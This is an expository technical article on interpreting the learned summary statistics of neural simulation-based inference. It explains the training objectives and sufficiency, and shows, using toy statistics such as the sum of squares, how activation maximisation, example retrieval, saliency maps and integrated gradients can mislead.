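# Activation Maximisation and Saliency Maps for Interpreting Learned Summary Statistics in Simulation-Based Inference

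## Simulation-based inference and learned summary statistics

Simulation-based inference is a family of statistical methods for estimating the parameters of a simulator, a program that produces synthetic data from chosen parameter values and random numbers. Population geneticists, cosmologists and neuroscientists use it when they can run a model forwards but cannot write down the probability that it would produce the data they observed. In many current versions, part of a neural network compresses each dataset into a short vector of numbers, the learned summary statistics. All the analysis's conclusions about the parameters depend on these numbers, but nobody chose them or labelled what they represent. Researchers have borrowed tools from computer vision to find out what they encode: activation maximisation (searching for an input that makes one of the numbers as large as possible), example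 retrieval (ranking datasets by one of the numbers and inspecting the highest) and saliency maps (measuring how strongly each part of the input affects a number). How much these tools can reveal depends partly on how the network learns the statistics and which of their properties training determines.

### Simulators without a usable likelihood

The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability of a dataset x given parameter values θ. Bayesian inference multiplies it by a prior p(θ), which expresses beliefs about the parameters before seeing the data, and rescales the product to give the posterior p(θ | x), the distribution over parameter values given the data. Classical methods for computing posteriors evaluate the likelihood repeatedly, but running a simulator yields samples from p(x | θ), not its value.

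Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, use a ball throw to show where the difficulty lies. Their program takes a throwing angle, draws a random tailwind and a random measurement error, and returns a distance. To get the likelihood of 13 metres at a given angle, one has to add up the probability of every combination of wind and error that would put the ball there. In general the sum is an integral over all the random draws ξ that the program makes along the way:

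p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, ξ | θ) dξ

This is feasible for the ball, but for a complex simulator it means integrating over every possible execution of the program, as Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe put it in *The frontier of simulation-based inference* (2019). *Mining gold from implicit models to improve likelihood-free inference* (2018) mentions simulators in which a single observation involves many millions of hidden variables.

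A likelihood can also be intractable because the data don't record the history that produced them. In *Unifying Summary Statistic Selection for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Hoffmann and Onnela (2022) use a model of a growing tree, a network without loops. Nodes arrive one at a time, and each attaches to an existing node with probability proportional to k^θ, where k is the number of connections the existing node already has. If the order of arrival were known, the likelihood would be a simple product. But the data contain only the finished tree, so computing the likelihood requires summing over every order consistent with it, and there are far too many orders for all but very small trees.

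### Comparing hand-made summaries

The older way around the problem is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). ABC draws a parameter value from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps the value if the simulated dataset lies within some tolerance of the observed one, repeating until it has kept enough values. A small tolerance gives a more accurate posterior than a large one but rejects nearly every value. Close matches also become rarer as the dataset contains more numbers, even when the parameter value is right.

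So practitioners compared summaries instead of raw data. In the population-genetics problem that Hoffmann and Onnela use as a test, each simulation contains 50 haplotypes (stretches of DNA whose variants tend to pass together from parent to offspring) of 5,001 base pairs. Six expert summaries replace this data, including the number of distinct haplotypes and the frequency of the most common one. For the growing trees, the candidate summaries were two measures of how unequally the connections are spread, the diameter of the tree, and a score for its most central node.

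Expert summaries are easy to interpret, but they may discard information that matters for inference. On the trees, Hoffmann and Onnela found that the expert summaries narrowed down the attachment parameter but gave much worse posteriors than summaries that a network had learned.

### Training the summary and the posterior together

Neural posterior estimation drops the distance comparison. A summary network s, often called an embedding network, maps a dataset to a short vector s(x). A density estimator q then maps this vector to a probability distribution over θ. In the simplest case, q outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian. A popular choice today is a normalising flow, which transforms a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution through a chain of invertible steps.

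Training goes as follows. Draw θ from the prior, run the simulator to get x, compute s(x), and look up the density that q assigns to the very θ that produced x. Then adjust the weights of both networks by gradient descent so that this density goes up. Over many simulated pairs, the procedure minimises

L = E[ −log q(θ | s(x)) ]

where the average runs over parameters from the prior and data from the simulator. No likelihood appears anywhere.

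It may not be obvious why this should produce good summaries, since the loss scores only the final distribution. The loss, however, splits into three parts:

L = H(θ | x) + E[ KL( p(θ | x) ‖ p(θ | s(x)) ) ] + E[ KL( p(θ | s(x)) ‖ q(θ | s(x)) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when they are identical. H(θ | x) is the uncertainty about θ that remains given the full data, and no network can change it. The middle term measures the information about θ lost in the summary, and the last term measures how poorly q approximates the posterior given the summary. *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference* (Bansal, Poudel and Scott, 2026) proves the separation of the last two terms and shows that the middle one equals the information about θ in the data minus the information about θ in the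 summary.

A better density estimator can therefore shrink the last term but not the middle one. If s has discarded relevant information, only changing s can reduce the loss further, and the gradient does this by flowing through q into s. *Two-way Guidance* (Zhai, Pachman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the posterior objective guiding the summary. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* (Li and Tang, 2026) proves that, with a sufficiently flexible q, minimising L selects the summary whose posterior is closest on average to the full-data posterior. In the ideal limit of enough training and expressive enough networks, the learned posterior equals the true one, as *Missing data in amortized simulation-based neural posterior estimation* (Wang, Hasenauer and Schälte, 2024) restates.

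Density estimators have limited flexibility in practice, but a summary learned with a poor one can still be informative. Hoffmann and Onnela deliberately paired a summary network with a mixture of two Gaussians, which was too simple to fit the posteriors in their benchmark. The resulting posterior estimates were poor, but ordinary ABC using the learned summary performed almost as well as sampling from the exact likelihood.

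The loss penalises s for losing information about θ but not for keeping irrelevant information. This matters when interpreting s. Suppose a dataset consists of U, which contains all the information about θ, and V, which is irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues point out that the summaries U and (U, V) give identical posteriors, so no criterion based on posterior accuracy can distinguish them. A learned summary may therefore respond to features that carry no information about θ, and an explanation that highlights such a feature could still describe the network correctly.

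### Sufficiency

A summary that makes the middle term zero is sufficient, meaning that it retains all the information in the data about the parameters, so p(θ | s(x)) = p(θ | x). *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) gives the classical test for sufficiency, which is whether the likelihood factors as h(x) · f(s(x); θ), where the factor containing θ depends on the data only through s(x).

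The standard example is a set of n measurements from a Gaussian whose mean is known to be zero and whose variance σ² is unknown. Multiplying the n densities together gives

p(x | σ²) = (2πσ²)^(−n/2) · exp( −(x₁² + … + xₙ²) / 2σ² )

The data enter the likelihood only through their sum of squares, so the sum of squares is sufficient. For example, the datasets (5, 5, 5, 5) and (1, −1, 7, −7) both have a sum of squares of 100, so they give the same posterior for the variance under any given prior. The measurements can't be reconstructed from that sum, but as *Fuse It or Lose It* (2023) notes, a summary only has to suffice for inferring the parameters.

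Such cases are rare. Hoffmann and Onnela cite a 1936 theorem that sufficient statistics of a fixed size exist only for the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian but few realistic simulators. Training can at most produce the best summary that the architecture allows under the prior that generated the training data, which is a weaker result than sufficiency.

The prior can change which summary statistic is most informative. Hoffmann and Onnela constructed a model whose parameter sets the variance of the data when it is negative and the mean when it is positive, and allowed only one summary, either the sample mean or the logarithm of the sample variance. With a prior centred on −1, the log variance carried 0.70 nats of information about the parameter (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the mean carried 0.02. With a prior centred on +1, the log variance carried no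 measurable information and the mean carried 0.98 nats. So two networks with the same architecture and simulator could learn quite different summaries if trained with different priors, and an explanation of one might not apply to the other.

### What the training target fixes

Not every network that researchers try to interpret comes from joint training, and the differences affect what an explanation can be about.

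The loss for a jointly trained summary network scores q(θ | s(x)) as a whole, not the individual outputs of s(x). It therefore doesn't require any output to correspond to a parameter or a feature of the data, though one may happen to.

Networks that output parameter estimates differ in that each output has a label from the start. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues explain how the loss determines what each output estimates. Squared error trains each output towards the posterior mean of its parameter, while other losses produce the posterior variance or a chosen quantile. Maximising the output for the mutation rate, for example, is a search for data that lead the network to estimate a high mutation rate. The researcher still has to discover which features of the data the network relies on.

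The fixed meaning can also be the wrong one. In the ball-throw example, a low and a high angle can both produce 13 metres but the angles between them cannot, so the posterior mean can be an angle that would not give the observed distance. Hoffmann and Onnela's benchmark is an extreme case, because its posterior is symmetric around zero and so has a mean of zero for every dataset. Their nonlinear network learned to output that mean accurately, so its summary left the analysis exactly as uncertain as the prior.

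The remaining group consists of classifiers, which are trained on simulated data from several competing models and output a probability for each model. Merten and colleagues, whose work Hoffmann and Onnela discuss, trained convolutional networks to distinguish nine cosmological models this way. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the same loss L with the model's label in place of θ, so a well-trained network outputs each model's posterior probability. This probability assumes that one of the candidate models is true. The output also reflects what separates these particular models, which may have little to do with what is physically distinctive about any one of them.

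In both estimators and classifiers, only the final output has a label. Researchers fairly often use an earlier layer as the summary, and the numbers in that layer are unlabelled.

### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

The logarithm of the sum of squares, T, is also sufficient, as are T/n, 1/T and −T³, because each of them determines T. Charnock, Lavaux and Wandelt saw this in *Automatic physical inference with information maximising neural networks* (2018) when they plotted a network's output against an exact sufficient statistic and the points followed a slight curve instead of a straight line. They correctly concluded that the curvature was not a concern.

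This freedom is fairly harmless when the summary is a single number. A continuous one-to-one transformation either preserves or reverses the order of the datasets, so those with the most extreme values stay extreme. The problem is serious when the summary has two or more numbers. Suppose a summary network has two outputs, a and b, where a follows the mutation rate and b follows the recombination rate. The pair (a + b, a − b) holds the same information, but neither of its members follows either rate alone. Training does not favour the readable pair. If the density estimator begins by multiplying the summary by a weight matrix, as many do, changing that matrix can undo any invertible linear mixing and leave the loss unchanged.

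Comparisons between networks have to allow for this. Hoffmann and Onnela compared what their posterior-mean network and their jointly trained network had learned about the genetic simulations. They first standardised the two sets of summaries, then aligned them with a Procrustes transformation, which finds the rotation that brings one set of points closest to another. They found that the aligned summaries were very similar.

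The number of outputs is also a weak guide to how many features a network has learned. *BayesFlow 2*, a software paper (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), recommends at least two to four times as many summaries as parameters, and Zammit-Mangion and colleagues cite networks with 128. Li and Tang gave a network ten outputs for a problem whose smallest sufficient statistic has five dimensions, and found that five directions in the output space accounted for over 95% of the variance, so the ten coordinates were largely redundant mixtures. One coordinate may also combine several features, since a single real number can in principle hold a great deal of information.

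Estimators can be designed to restrict this freedom. Zhai and colleagues study estimators that depend on the summary only linearly, which rules out most arbitrary nonlinear transformations of it. Its components can still be mixed linearly, and they state that they do not aim to recover a particular sufficient statistic.

Applying an invertible transformation to a summary statistic s does not change which datasets are mapped to the same vector. The differences between datasets that s ignores therefore do not depend on the choice of coordinates. What an individual coordinate encodes, however, may be specific to one training run.

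### Haplotype matrices and convergence maps

Two types of data are common in attempts to explain learned summaries. One is the haplotype matrix, a table of zeros and ones in which each row is a sampled chromosome and each column is a site where the sample varies. A 1 typically means that the chromosome carries the mutated version at that site. The order of the rows is arbitrary, but the columns follow position along the chromosome, and correlations between columns reflect shared ancestry and recombination. Geneticists use these tables to infer mutation and recombination rates, past population sizes or natural selection.

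A convergence map is an image of projected matter density on the sky. Matter between a distant galaxy and the observer slightly distorts the galaxy's image, an effect called weak gravitational lensing. Cosmologists use the distortions of many galaxies to reconstruct how much matter, most of it dark, lies along each line of sight. The parameters of interest are typically the average density of matter in the universe and how strongly it clumps. Because its pixels take continuous values, a convergence map is much more like the photographs for which the explanation tools were invented than a haplotype matrix is.

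### Why scientists want to know what a summary encodes

The usual way to check whether a trained network can be trusted is to test its calibration. Over many simulated datasets, its 90% intervals should contain the true parameter 90% of the time. Kühmichel and colleagues stress that passing such a check is necessary but does not show that the posterior is correct, since a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior also passes. A calibration score also doesn't show which features of the data drove the result.

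Researchers also hope to learn something by interpreting the learned statistics. In Hoffmann and Onnela's benchmark, the data had a mean of zero and a variance of one whatever the parameter, so neither statistic was informative. Their network applied the same function to each measurement and averaged the results, so they could plot the function. It separated values near ±1 from values near zero or far out, and a combination of the first three even moments matched it well. They call the appropriate summary obvious in retrospect. Geneticists and cosmologists would like to discover new statistics in the same way, but a function of a whole matrix or image has too many inputs to plot.

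The most pressing reason is that simulators are wrong in places. Deistler and colleagues warn that neural methods can behave erratically on data the simulator could not have produced. If the ball-throw program assumes a weak tailwind and a real gust carries the ball further than any simulation, the network may return neither a very uncertain posterior nor the nearest sensible one. Scientists who design summaries by hand can leave out features that they know the simulator gets wrong. With joint training, any feature that predicts θ in the simulations can enter the summary, including one that exists only because of a simplification in the simulator. Kühmichel and colleagues describe checks that flag a real dataset when its summary vector looks unusual among the simulated ones. Those checks do not identify the feature responsible, and they can miss a flaw that shifts the summary to another ordinary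 value.

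## How activation maximisation, example retrieval and saliency maps work

A function of several thousand inputs is impossible to plot, so each of the methods borrowed from computer vision examines a narrower aspect of it. Activation maximisation searches for the input that would give a summary its highest value, example retrieval finds the existing datasets with the highest values, and saliency maps show how a small change to each entry of a single dataset would affect the summary. Attribution methods such as integrated gradients also start from a single dataset, but they take the difference between the summary's value on that dataset and its value on a reference input, the baseline, and divide it among the dataset's entries.

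Correct answers to these questions can look nothing alike. It helps to try the methods on a summary that needs no explaining, the sum of squares:

s(x) = x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²

The sum of squares, s, is sufficient for the variance of Gaussian measurements with a known mean of zero. Every entry contributes according to its size, regardless of its sign or position. For the dataset x = (1, −2, 3), s is 14.

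### Gradient ascent on the input

Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the network's weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced it for networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. The procedure starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's value a(x) with respect to every input entry, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats until the value stops rising:

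xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂x

For the sum of squares, the gradient is 2x, so each step multiplies the whole input by 1 + 2ε. The ascent diverges because s has no maximum. With ε = 0.1, every entry grows by 20% per step and is about 9,100 times its original size after fifty steps.

Erhan and colleagues prevented this by bounding the norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of squared entries. After each step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images, so that the search became

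x* = arg max a(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

For the sum of squares, the bound stops the divergence but doesn't single out an input, because every input of norm ρ has s = ρ² and is therefore a maximiser. The gradient points along x, so each step lengthens x without changing its direction, and the rescaling shortens it again. The final image is the starting noise at a different brightness, and any structure a researcher sees in it was already in that noise.

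Repeating the search from several starts would expose the problem. Erhan and colleagues used nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most of them led to roughly the same pattern. On the sum of squares, nine starts would give nine unrelated patterns with identical values of s, strongly suggesting that the unit ignores most differences between inputs. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) built on this idea by searching for a batch of images at once. Their method rewards images that activate the unit strongly and differ from one another, to discover which changes the unit ignores. On the sum of squares, such a batch would scatter over the sphere.

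Agreement between starts is harder to interpret. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reports that different starts often converge to similar images, even though a unit may respond to several kinds of input. One face-detecting unit, for example, responded to both human and lion faces. Nine matching images may therefore show only the kind of input that gradient ascent reaches most easily.

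### What the penalties add to the picture

On image networks, unrestricted ascent usually produces patterns that excite the unit but that no person can recognise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, attribute this largely to the gradient, which often has large components at high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) and follow the gradient of the difference:

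xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂a(xₜ)/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R(xₜ)/∂x

The simplest penalty is on the norm. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised a(x) − λ‖x‖², which made the classes learned by an image classifier recognisable. For the sum of squares, the penalised objective is (1 − λ)‖x‖², so the ascent still diverges if λ < 1, the input shrinks to zero if λ > 1, and all inputs score the same if λ = 1. Simonyan and colleagues also started from a blank image instead of noise. The gradient of s is zero there, so the ascent would never move and would return the minimum of s.

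A smoothness penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring entries. Common choices are total variation, which measures how much an image changes between adjacent pixels, and a sum of squared differences such as μ Σ(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)². Combined with a norm bound, this penalty produces a misleading picture of the sum of squares. Since s is constant on the sphere, the penalty alone determines the maximum, which is a flat input with every entry equal to ρ/√n or every entry equal to −ρ/√n. The plain sum Σx, which tracks the mean, has gradient (1, 1, …, 1) everywhere, so norm-bounded ascent reaches the flat positive input from almost any start. A statistic of the variance and a statistic of the mean can therefore yield the same picture. Repeated starts would not help much, because they would all give flat inputs that differ only in sign.

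Smoothness penalties can also erase real features, because they discourage legitimate edges along with the noise (*Feature Visualization*, 2017). If a cosmological network relies on fine structure in convergence maps, a heavily smoothed image will not show it.

With jitter, the program shifts the image by a small random amount before each step, and sometimes rotates or rescales it as well, so only patterns that still raise the unit's value after the shift build up over many steps. Shifting has no effect on the sum of squares, s, if entries that leave one edge re-enter at the other. Jitter assumes that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. That is reasonable for a cluster of galaxies in a map of the sky, but less reasonable for a haplotype matrix centred on a site that may be under selection, where distance from the centre carries information.

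Zhu and Cangelosi combine such random transformations with a change of coordinates. They describe the image as a sum of waves and run the ascent on the waves' amplitudes instead of on the pixels. *Feature Visualization* recommends scaling the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy in natural images, and notes that this doesn't move the maxima but does affect which one the search reaches. The effect is large for the sum of squares, which has a sphere of maxima. The recommended scaling gives long waves bigger steps than short ones, so the long waves grow larger and the picture comes out smooth, even though the statistic doesn't depend on smoothness.

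A researcher therefore needs to know how much of a picture comes from the penalties. One quick check is to run the same search, with the same settings, on a statistic with a known formula. A researcher can also restrict the search more strongly, for example to the outputs of a generator network trained to produce realistic data. *Feature Visualization* describes the strongest restriction as choosing among existing examples instead of synthesising new ones.

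### Ranking simulated datasets

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe the standard retrieval method in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. It computes the unit's value a(x) for each of N datasets, sorts the datasets from highest to lowest value, and keeps the first k. In a convolutional network, a channel applies the same filter at every position, so it produces many values for each dataset. Ranking datasets by the sum of these values favours those in which the feature occurs in many places, while ranking by the maximum favours those with one strong occurrence.

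Retrieval is more attractive for simulated data than for photographs. Every retrieved dataset is a valid input, because the simulator produced it. The researcher can generate as many datasets as computing resources allow, and knows the parameters behind each one. If the program saves its hidden random draws, the researcher can also check how a high-scoring dataset arose, for example whether a haplotype matrix came from a population that had recently shrunk.

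Retrieved examples can be hard to interpret because each dataset contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, it could be responding to either the bird or the branch. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation does better because it separates the cause of a unit's response from things that merely accompany the cause. Nguyen and colleagues add that inspecting only the top nine images, a common practice, may reveal just one of several features that a unit responds to. Inspecting examples with middling and low outputs as well as high ones helps reveal the others. For a learned summary, the datasets with the lowest outputs deserve as much attention as those with the highest, because training does not fix the sign of the output.

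Achtibat and colleagues also object that a high activation doesn't always mean the rest of the network uses it. They propose ranking examples instead by a relevance score, which measures how much the unit contributed to a particular output. The objection also applies to learned summaries, because a coordinate might vary a great deal between datasets while the density estimator gives it almost no weight. Its top examples would then explain very little about the posterior.

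### How far into the tail retrieval reaches

Simulating more data raises the top score very slowly. Suppose that a summary's values follow a Gaussian distribution across simulations. The expected maximum of N draws, in standard deviations above the mean, is roughly

√(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) / (2√(2 ln N))

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. This gives about 3.9 for 10,000 draws, 4.9 for a million and 5.7 for a hundred million. Each hundredfold increase in computing buys about one more standard deviation, or slightly less. A dataset ten standard deviations out would take on the order of 10²³ simulations.

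Gradient ascent does not have this difficulty. The sum of squares of 100 standard Gaussian measurements averages 100, and the highest sum among 10,000 simulated datasets will be around 160. Ascent from an average dataset with ε = 0.1 reaches 144 after one step and 207 after two, but it does this by leaving the range of data that the simulator is likely to produce. The slow growth of the maximum among simulated datasets matters little for most scientific purposes, because the network will be applied to data that resemble the simulations. However, it means that retrieved examples show a feature in a moderate form, mixed with everything else that varies between datasets.

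### When the top examples only show extreme parameters

Retrieval has another problem that is specific to inference. The network learns summaries that track the parameters, so the datasets with the highest values of a summary tend to be those simulated with extreme parameter values. These datasets share the features that those parameter values produce, including features the summary does not respond to.

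Suppose each dataset contains 100 zero-mean Gaussian measurements, with the standard deviation σ drawn uniformly between 1 and 3, and the network has learned the sum of squares, s. At any fixed σ, s/100 averages σ² and typically varies by only about 14%, whereas σ² ranges from 1 to 9 across datasets. Nearly all the datasets with the highest s will therefore have σ close to 3. They will also have a large maximum, a wide range and many values beyond any given threshold. A network that had learned the largest measurement instead would retrieve similar datasets. The researcher would learn that the summary rises with σ, which a scatter plot of the summary against σ would show more simply.

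Repeating the ranking within a narrow range of parameter values reduces this problem. Among simulations with σ between 1.98 and 2.02, σ² varies by about 2% either way, well below the 14% due to chance, so differences in the summary come mostly from chance variation in the data rather than from σ. Ranking by the largest measurement then retrieves datasets with one extreme outlier, while ranking by the sum of squares retrieves datasets in which many measurements are somewhat larger than usual. The two rankings still overlap because an outlier also raises the sum of squares, but they are much easier to distinguish than before.

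Filtering an existing collection this way discards most of the simulations. The band contains 2% of the prior, which leaves 200 of 10,000 simulations, and the highest of 200 Gaussian scores is only about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Equally narrow bands on two independent parameters would leave about four simulations. It is better to run new simulations with every parameter that varies in training held fixed, including those of no scientific interest, because any of them can confound the ranking. Several bands are worth trying, because a network may rely on one feature when σ is small and another when it is large.

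If the ranked quantity is an estimate of σ, the top datasets within a band are those whose σ the network overestimates most. They show what in the data raises the estimate when the true σ is no larger.

### Gradients at a single dataset

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the saliency map by analogy with a linear model. If an output is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the weight wᵢ gives the effect of changing entry i. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular dataset x₀ a linear function approximates it:

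a(x) ≈ a(x₀) + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where wᵢ = ∂a/∂xᵢ at x₀

A single backward pass through the network gives all the wᵢ, and arranging them in the layout of the input gives the map. The alternative is to change each entry slightly, one at a time, and rerun the network after each change. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) does this for small photographs. This method needs no derivatives, but it takes one run per entry, or 65,536 runs for a map of 256 by 256 pixels.

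At x = (1, −2, 3), the gradient of the sum of squares s is (2, −4, 6). Raising the third entry by 0.01 would raise s by about 0.06. Raising the second by the same amount would lower s by about 0.04, because it moves −2 closer to zero. Simonyan and colleagues plotted magnitudes, here (2, 4, 6), which works for locating an object in a photograph. For a scientific summary, the sign is worth keeping. In cosmology, for example, the sign shows whether extra matter in a given pixel would raise or lower the summary.

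The saliency map of the sum of squares is the data multiplied by two. More generally, any quadratic statistic Σ Kᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ with symmetric K has gradient 2Kx, which is a filtered copy of the data. The power spectrum, the summary most familiar to cosmologists, is a statistic of this kind and measures the strength of fluctuations at each length scale. Its saliency map would be strongest at the peaks and troughs of the filtered map. If a network's saliency map is strongest around dense clusters and deep voids, the network has not necessarily learned to detect them, because a statistic that treats every pixel alike would give a similar map. A saliency map's resemblance to the data is therefore weak evidence about what the network learned, which is one reason researchers also test whether maps change when they randomise the network's weights.

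A gradient can also be zero where an entry matters. In the dataset (0, −2, 3) the first entry has zero gradient, yet changing it to 5 would raise s by 25. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0. This is usually called saturation, and it is likely in parameter estimates near the edge of the prior. If the prior excludes values above 3, the exact posterior mean can never exceed 3, so when the data strongly favour a large value, the output levels off and the gradients shrink across the whole saliency map.

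### Input times gradient and integrated gradients

Multiplying each gradient by the corresponding entry of x converts a measure of sensitivity into something closer to a contribution. For a linear model without a constant term, the products wᵢxᵢ add up exactly to the output. For the sum of squares, the products are (2, 8, 18), which add up to 28, twice the value of s. They overstate the contributions because they use the gradient at x for the whole path from zero to x, although the gradient grows steadily along that path.

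Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline b to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂a(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients can be approximated by averaging the gradients at m evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline to the input, then multiplying by the input minus the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. For the sum of squares with a zero baseline, their formula gives (m + 1)/m times the exact value, so it is 5% too high with 20 points. With a single point and the same baseline, it reduces to input times gradient.

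The exact integral for the sum of squares is xᵢ² − bᵢ². From a baseline of zeros, the attributions are (1, 4, 9), which sum to 14. In general, attributions sum to a(x) − a(b), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Checking this sum tests whether m is large enough. Completeness also deals with saturation, since the flat example above gets an attribution of 1 at x = 2.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so when the statistic depends on combinations of entries, dividing the total among them involves a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while an alternative that averages over the possible orders of switching the entries on gives each entry half. They concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. They had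 derived their method from axioms and argued that it was the only one of its type to treat interchangeable inputs equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the claims with different sets of axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. All of these results take the baseline as given.

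Attributions also don't show how the network combines entries. At (1, 3), integrated gradients from zero gives 1.5 to each entry for both the product x₁x₂ and the sum 1.5·x₁² + x₂²/6. Much of the information in a haplotype matrix lies in correlations between columns, so a geneticist who sees two columns highlighted can't tell whether the network compares them or counts something in each separately.

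### The choice of baseline

The attributions for the same dataset are (0, 3, 8) with a baseline of ones, instead of (1, 4, 9). The first entry's attribution is zero because the entry equals its baseline value. With a baseline of twos, the attributions are (−3, 0, 5). The second entry's attribution is zero even though the entry is 4 away from its baseline, because −2 and 2 have the same square. All three sets of attributions are correct, but each explains the difference between the output of 14 and a different baseline output, which is 0 for the original set, 3 for the baseline of ones and 12 for the baseline of twos.

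*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates the danger with a medical model that uses blood sugar. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but if zero is used as a neutral baseline, a patient with that level would get an attribution of zero for it, because the entry equals its baseline. In images, black pixels never appear important under a black baseline, even when they make up the object.

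What an all-zero baseline represents depends on the data. In a convergence map, zero stands for average density, so the baseline is a perfectly uniform universe, which is a reasonable comparison. In a haplotype matrix, zeros mark the original version of a site. An all-zero baseline then allows only the ones to receive attribution, however much the network relies on where the zeros are. It also describes a sample with no variation, which cannot occur in a table of variable sites.

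*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternative baselines. Using the image farthest from the input within the allowed pixel range avoids hiding pixels that match the baseline, but that image contains a lot of information about the input, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy of the input gives more weight to fine detail, because pixels similar to their neighbours barely change when blurred. Random noise doesn't favour any pixel value, but a single noise image will match the input at some pixels by chance and hide them, which is a reason to average over many baselines.

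### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP does this averaging. It draws a baseline b at random from a chosen distribution and a point α uniformly between 0 and 1, then averages over the draws:

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂a(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ ]

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) derived this formula with the training data as the baselines and called it expected gradients. It beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark scores for synthetic data with correlated features, but usually by little. On one typical score, expected gradients got 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67 and plain gradients 0.10. The low score for plain gradients isn't surprising, because these benchmarks test how well a method identifies contributions, and a gradient measures sensitivity.

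For the sum of squares, φᵢ = xᵢ² − E[bᵢ²]. Standard Gaussian baselines give (0, 3, 8), the same as a baseline of ones. Their average is zero, but a baseline of zero gives (1, 4, 9), so averaging attributions over baselines differs from using the average baseline. The attributions now add up to the difference between s(x) and the expected value of s over the baselines. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that a broad distribution therefore explains a gap from an expected reference, not from any particular one. With a single baseline, the method reduces to a randomised version of integrated gradients.

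Captum, a widely used library for explaining neural networks, draws only five samples by default and uses zero as the baseline if the user supplies none. With standard Gaussian baselines and five samples, the standard errors for the three entries of the running example would be about 1.0, 1.8 and 3.1, against true values of 0, 3 and 8. Captum can also add noise to the input. According to its documentation, interpreting the results as SHAP values, a game-theoretic measure of contribution, assumes that the input features are independent. But neighbouring pixels in a convergence map and nearby columns in a haplotype matrix are strongly dependent.

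### Mixed summaries give mixed explanations

A network that learns the mean and variance of Gaussian data might output s₁ = Σx and s₂ = Σx². It might equally well output the mixtures s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂. The explanations, however, differ. At x = (1, −2, 3) they are:

| Method | Σx | Σx² | Σx + Σx² | Σx − Σx² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1, 1) | (2, −4, 6) | (3, −3, 7) | (−1, 5, −5) |
| Input times gradient | (1, −2, 3) | (2, 8, 18) | (3, 6, 21) | (−1, −10, −15) |
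| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | (1, −2, 3) | (1, 4, 9) | (2, 2, 12) | (0, −6, −6) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1 | (0, −3, 2) | (0, 3, 8) | (0, 0, 10) | (0, −6, −6) |

The second entry ties for least important in Σx + Σx² and for most important in Σx − Σx² when entries are ranked by the size of the gradient. Two research groups could therefore train equally good networks, compute a saliency map for the first output coordinate of each, and publish contradictory accounts of which entries matter in the same dataset.

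Activation maximisation does no better. On a sphere of fixed norm, Σx² is constant, so both mixtures reach their maximum at the same input as Σx, with all entries equal and positive, and this input shows no trace of the variance. If the norm is free, Σx + Σx² grows without bound, while Σx − Σx² has a single maximum with every entry equal to ½, a value that corresponds to nothing in the problem.

One of the axioms behind integrated gradients, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Attributions can still differ between the two pairs of summaries here, because the pairs are equally informative but different functions. An interpretable-looking result isn't much reassurance either, since *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions among a vision network's units often produce interpretable pictures, though less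 often than single units do.

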